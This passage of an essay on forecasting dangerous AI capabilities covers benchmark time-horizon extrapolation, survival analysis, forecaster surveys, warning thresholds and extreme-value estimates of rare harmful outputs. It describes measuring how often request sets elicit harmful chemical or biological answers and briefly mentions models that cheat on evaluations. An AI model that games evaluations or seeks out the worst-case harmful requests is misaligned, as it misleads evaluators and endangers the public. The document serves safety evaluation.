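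| 64 hours | 8 months | 12 months | 3 months |
| 200 hours | 15 months | 22 months | 4.5 months |
| 1,000 hours | 24 months | 36 months | 6 months |

The straight-line extrapolation of the benchmark score reaches 100% in six months, when the time horizon would be only about 45 hours. It treats the step from 200-hour to 1,000-hour tasks as no larger than the step from 32 to 64 hours. An error in the doubling time matters more for the longer tasks, moving the first predicted date by two months and the last by a year.

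Suppose the audit finds that the grading program for the 1,000-hour task rejects every correct answer. The hardest valid task then takes 200 hours, so the forecast for finishing the benchmark moves from 24 months to 15, and the score can't exceed 95%. An unnoticed fault in the 32-hour task would be more dangerous, because a year from now the model would still be failing a task it should have solved long before, and a forecaster could easily conclude that progress had stalled.

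The dates in the table are also too early for the shorter tasks, because they are for typical tasks of each length, and these four are not typical, since the model has already failed them. If doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success, a model with a 16-hour horizon has a one-in-three chance of completing a typical 32-hour task. It would then fail eight times in a row only 4% of the time, so a task it has failed eight times in a row is probably harder than its length suggests.

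To allow for this, suppose that difficulty varies around what the length implies, with a standard deviation of two doublings. A 32-hour task could then easily be as hard for the model as a typical task of 8 or 128 hours. Combining this prior with eight failed attempts on each task gives the following dates, with a doubling time of four months:

| Human time | From length alone | Median after eight failures | 80% range |
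|---|---|---|---|
| 32 hours | 4 months | 13 months | 7–21 months |
| 64 hours | 8 months | 15 months | 9–23 months |
| 200 hours | 15 months | 19 months | 11–28 months |
| 1,000 hours | 24 months | 26 months | 17–35 months |

The failures delay the forecast for the 32-hour task by nine months, but barely change the one for the 1,000-hour task, which the model was expected to fail anyway. The four dates also move closer together, so the order in which models will solve the tasks becomes much less certain.

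With real data the adjustment should be somewhat smaller, because repeated runs are not independent. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's runs at a METR task all had the same result 83% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent and success depended only on the model and the task's length. Variation in difficulty, which the example already includes, explains part of this gap. Their statistical model also allows for further correlation between runs, so it gives less weight to each repeated failure.

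The last step depends on how many of the four abilities the harm requires. If any one is enough, there is an even chance that the model reaches the first of them within about 11 months. If all four are needed, there is an even chance that it reaches them all within 27 months. Both figures count an ability as reached when the model succeeds half the time. Someone with ten independent tries has an even chance of at least one success when the model's success rate is only 6.7%, a rate it reaches about 15 months earlier on any given task.

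### How much the tail prior matters

The example assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for a model. METR's tasks support this only up to about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason it must hold for longer tasks, since difficulty may rise unusually slowly over some range, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, or unusually fast. If each doubling beyond 32 hours adds only half as much difficulty, the horizon method's forecast for the 1,000-hour task falls from 24 months to 14. If each adds one and a half times as much, the forecast rises to 34 months.

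The prior matters even more when nobody knows how long a task would take a person. Suppose a model has failed such a task 32 times, and the forecaster's prior for its difficulty is a bell curve centred on the model's ability. In the worked example, one unit on the Rasch scale corresponds to 5.8 months of progress. The forecast then depends almost entirely on the width of the bell curve:

| Standard deviation of the prior | Median time until an even chance of success | Chance of getting there within 18 months |
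|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 15 months | 83% |
| 3 units | 27 months | 10% |
| 10 units | 55 months | 1% |

All three forecasts use the same 32 failures, so a forecaster who reports only one forecast is mostly reporting an assumption. The most defensible way to set the prior's width is to check how long tasks on past benchmarks stayed unsolved. Where there is no such record, publishing separate forecasts for a narrow and a wide prior is better than averaging them, which hides the disagreement.

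Smaller modelling choices affect forecasts less. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in its statistical method. Correcting it lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, which moves a forecast by at most about six weeks if time horizons double every four months. But METR warns that its results become more sensitive to modelling choices as models solve more of its tasks.

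### Treating unsolved tasks as incomplete observations

Forecasters can use survival analysis to learn from tasks without knowing when models will solve them. Medical researchers use it to estimate how long patients live when some are still alive at the end of a study. Economists use it to study how long people stay unemployed, and engineers use it to study how long machines run before they break. For a benchmark, the equivalent of a death or a breakdown is the first time any model solves a task.

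An unsolved task is a "censored" observation, meaning its waiting time has a known minimum but no known end. *SurvPFN* (2026) points out that this is partial information, not missing data. *SurvICL* (2026) warns against discarding censored cases or treating them as if the event had happened.

Suppose that designers released ten tasks a year ago. Models solved six of them after 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 10 months, and have not solved the other four. A forecaster who discards those four gets an average waiting time of 5 months. Pretending that models solved them today gives 7.8 months. The simplest survival model assumes a constant chance of a solution each month. Its estimate of the average is the total time that all the tasks have waited, divided by the number of solutions:

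(30 + 4 × 12) / 6 = 13 months.

This is a large improvement, but the assumption of a constant chance is itself a tail prior. It implies that each of the four remaining tasks has an even chance of being solved within the next nine months, whether it takes people 32 hours or 1,000. The 1972 Cox model relaxes that assumption by letting the chance depend on features of each task, which could include how long the task takes people. *SurvICL* reports that several newer machine learning methods failed to beat the Cox model on small datasets, which is encouraging because benchmarks rarely have more than a few hundred tasks.

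Even the Cox model can't predict much beyond the longest time in the data. *Tabular Foundation Models Can Do Survival Analysis* (2026) notes that the data cannot determine a survival curve in a region with no observations. Faulty tasks cause another problem, because they may never be solved. The evidence for these methods comes from medicine, economics and engineering, so their accuracy on AI benchmarks is unknown. They are probably most useful for predicting how many tasks will be solved in the next year, and least useful for predicting when the hardest one will be.

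### Asking people to forecast milestones

Some dangerous capabilities have no good scale of difficulty. Forecasters can still ask a group of people when a model will reach a particular milestone, and the answers from several such surveys can now be checked.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers predictions of scores and risk levels for the end of 2025, made by 421 people, most of them early in their AI careers. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) about METR's time horizon at 80% success. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues collected predictions of Active Site's laboratory trial from 77 people before its results came out.

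| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Best Cybench score, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| OpenAI raises its biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear risk level to "high" in 2025 | 30% chance | Happened |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts) | 3.1 hours by May 8 |
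| Beginners with AI who complete the core laboratory tasks | 27% | 5.2% |

Forecasters did well on FrontierMath, where they had a recent score to start from and were predicting only a year ahead. They did worse on hacking and biological risk. Epoch AI thinks one reason is that forecasters expected companies to avoid reporting alarming results. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's later audit of faulty tasks implied a maximum score of 83.6%, below the 88% forecast, so checking the tasks first might have helped.

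The time-horizon forecast was low because it implied much slower growth than METR had already reported for the period since 2024. The best model had an 80% time horizon of 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April, so the forecast of 3.4 hours by December implies a doubling time of about seven months. Extending METR's trend since 2023, which had a doubling time of 131 days, would have given a forecast of nearly 6 hours.

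In the laboratory trial, people made the opposite mistake. The median virologist expected 40% of the beginners with AI to succeed and the median superforecaster expected 16%, but 5.2% did. Parry and colleagues caution that their groups were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions from an earlier tournament.

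Experts overestimated AI in the laboratory trial and underestimated it on the virology test, so a forecaster can't correct expert opinion by always adjusting it in the same direction. The main difference is that the virology test needed only written answers, while the trial needed people to carry out every step. Surveys are most useful when they ask for the probability of a result by each of several dates, specify the test exactly and show participants the recent trend.

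### Predicting rare behaviour from many near misses

Some harms depend on what a model does once in a million requests. Jones and colleagues developed a way to forecast such rare behavior in a fixed model as more people use it. Their method borrows from extreme value theory, which engineers and insurers use to estimate rare events, such as a once-in-a-century flood, from shorter records.

In Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, the starting point is each request's "elicitation probability" p, the chance that the model responds to it with a particular harmful behaviour. Even a request that the model nearly always refuses can have a p above zero. The method converts each p into a score,

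ψ = −log(−log p),

and fits a straight line to the ten highest scores, with ψ on one axis and the logarithm of how rare such a score is on the other. Extending the line gives the expected score of the worst request in a much larger set.

For example, suppose that one request in 100 has a p of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 1%. Then −log p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6, when the number of requests grows tenfold. At the same rate, two more tenfold increases reduce it to 2.0, so the worst of 100,000 requests should have a p of about 13%. A test with 1,000 requests might never have produced the harmful behaviour.

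In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to predict how likely the worst of 90,000 was to elicit it. Their forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across all their settings, their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores did so 72% of the time. How forecasters model the tail therefore affects safety, because underestimates can give false reassurance.

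Later work found that the extreme-value method can also give false reassurance. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied it to real requests marked as toxic and measured the chance that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models tested. This can happen when the tail is heavier than the straight line implies, or when real use includes a rare kind of request that the test set lacks. A forecast based only on common requests can't predict how a model responds to a rare kind if the two kinds are unrelated. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models to make their worst behaviour easier to predict, which reduced the squared error by a factor of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments.

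Measuring small probabilities usually takes many samples, but there are ways to reduce the number. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) made a model more willing to produce harmful answers, then corrected for this change when they calculated the original model's probability of producing them. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than testing the original directly. They also found that harmless-looking changes in wording could shift the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the probability for another.

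Unlike the worked example, these methods predict how often a given model will do something as use grows, not when a better model will be able to do it. Angell and colleagues' shortcut also depends on the model already having the information and usually refusing to give it. For a task beyond a model's ability, evaluators would need a closely related model that succeeds more often, which usually doesn't exist.

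### Scales, milestones and warning thresholds

Researchers disagree about how much to infer from unsolved tasks. Some extrapolate a scale of difficulty. The AI Futures Project originally did this with METR's time horizons to forecast when AI would replace human programmers at a leading company. Its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) adds evidence from revenue and from how much AI speeds up work.

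*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows both the appeal and the risk of this approach. It used METR's revised data to calculate that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. In November METR's doubling time was still about 3.6 months, or tenfold a year, so the estimated rate had held up well but the predicted slowdown had not yet come.

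Sceptics prefer to follow milestones, recording which tasks models can do without claiming to know how far apart the milestones are. Lewis's criticism of capability scales supports this view, as do Nguyen and Fithian's results to some extent. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the models' underlying ability and stretched that scale to fit METR's chart. The stretched scale matched the chart almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than their own time horizons did. METR's chart may therefore track general ability on its tasks more closely than it tracks human hours.

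That is a good reason to doubt statements such as "this model can do 40-hour tasks", but a weaker reason to abandon forecasts. Forecasters can't put dates on a list of milestones without assuming a rate of progress, and even saying that a milestone is "years away" assumes one. Milestones are most useful as a check on the scale. If models solve the 200-hour task before the 32-hour one, the forecaster should recheck both tasks and rely less on the scale.

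A third approach is to act on early warnings instead of predicting dates. Evaluators choose an easier "precursor" ability that should appear before the dangerous one, and developers commit to adding safeguards once a model has it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes two ways this can fail. The gap between the two abilities may be so small that models cross it before the next round of testing, or the dangerous ability may appear without the precursor. *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that developers should state and defend their assumptions about both possibilities.

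Setting the threshold requires a forecast after all. If evaluators test every E months, safeguards take R months to put in place, and the time horizon doubles every T months, the warning task should be no longer than

t(danger) × 2^(−(E + R)/T).

Suppose the dangerous task takes people 1,000 hours, tests take place every three months, and safeguards take six months to prepare. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, the warning task should take people at most 210 hours. If it doubles every three months instead, a 210-hour threshold could leave less than four months to prepare the safeguards, and the warning task should take at most 125 hours.

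Extrapolation is fairly well justified for tasks only a few doublings beyond the current time horizon, because the trend has been regular and the errors so far have usually been months rather than years. For tasks like the 1,000-hour one, no data support the scale. A threshold with a generous margin is safer for these tasks than a forecast date, and the forecast is mainly useful for choosing the margin.

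### The cost of a late warning and of a false alarm

A median date is the right one to act on only if acting too late and acting too early are equally bad. Let L be the cost of a late warning and C the cost of a false alarm. Acting is worthwhile once the probability that the capability has arrived exceeds

C / (C + L).

If a late warning is nine times as harmful as an early one, safeguards should be ready by the date when the forecast gives a 10% chance that AI can do the task. For the 1,000-hour task in the worked example, that date is month 17, while the median date is month 26. If preparing the safeguards takes six months, the work should begin in month 11.

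The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts to imagine that AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. Their median estimate of the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. On these estimates, the safeguards would prevent at least 850 expected deaths a year, or at least 85 if there were only a 10% chance that AI had this ability. These are opinions about an imagined situation, but they suggest that screening could be worthwhile long before anyone is confident that AI has the ability.

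False alarms, though, can lead to restrictions that slow useful medical and security research, and after several of them people may ignore later warnings. They are a real possibility. In the laboratory trial, forecasters expected about five times as many beginners with AI to succeed as actually did. After they learned the results, their median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

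The best way to reduce this conflict is to match the response to the probability. More tests and an audit of the remaining tasks take little effort, so a 5% chance may justify them. Delaying a release is far more disruptive and needs stronger evidence, unless the possible harm is so large that even a small chance justifies it. A single probability threshold for every response will trigger the tests and audit too late or the delay too early.

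### What evaluators should publish

To follow this procedure, forecasters need the number of attempts and successes on each task, not just an aggregate score. A score counts a task as failed whether the model failed once or 100 times. But at 95% confidence, one failure in one attempt allows a success rate of up to 95%, while 100 failures in 100 attempts allow only up to 3%. Evaluators should also report the budget, the tools and any attempts they excluded, for example because the model cheated.

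Forecasters should state who, if anyone, has audited each unsolved task and what the auditors found. A task that a human expert has solved from the instructions alone is much better evidence of a model's limits than one that nobody has checked. When evaluators correct a task, they should keep its old results separate from the new ones so that the correction doesn't look like progress.

Evaluators should report human completion times in the same detail. METR disclosed that it had estimated most of the times for its longest tasks. A forecaster who knows that a 30-hour figure is an estimate can give it a wider range. Evaluators should also report how many people tried each task and how many failed, because averaging only the successful attempts can make a very hard task look short.

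Publishing the tasks used to test dangerous capabilities could help an attacker or let developers train models on them. Evaluators can avoid most of this risk by giving each task a neutral label and publishing only its results, human time and audit status. Independent researchers can then find problems that the evaluator missed. Nguyen and Fithian, for example, could not have done their reanalysis if METR had published only its time horizons.
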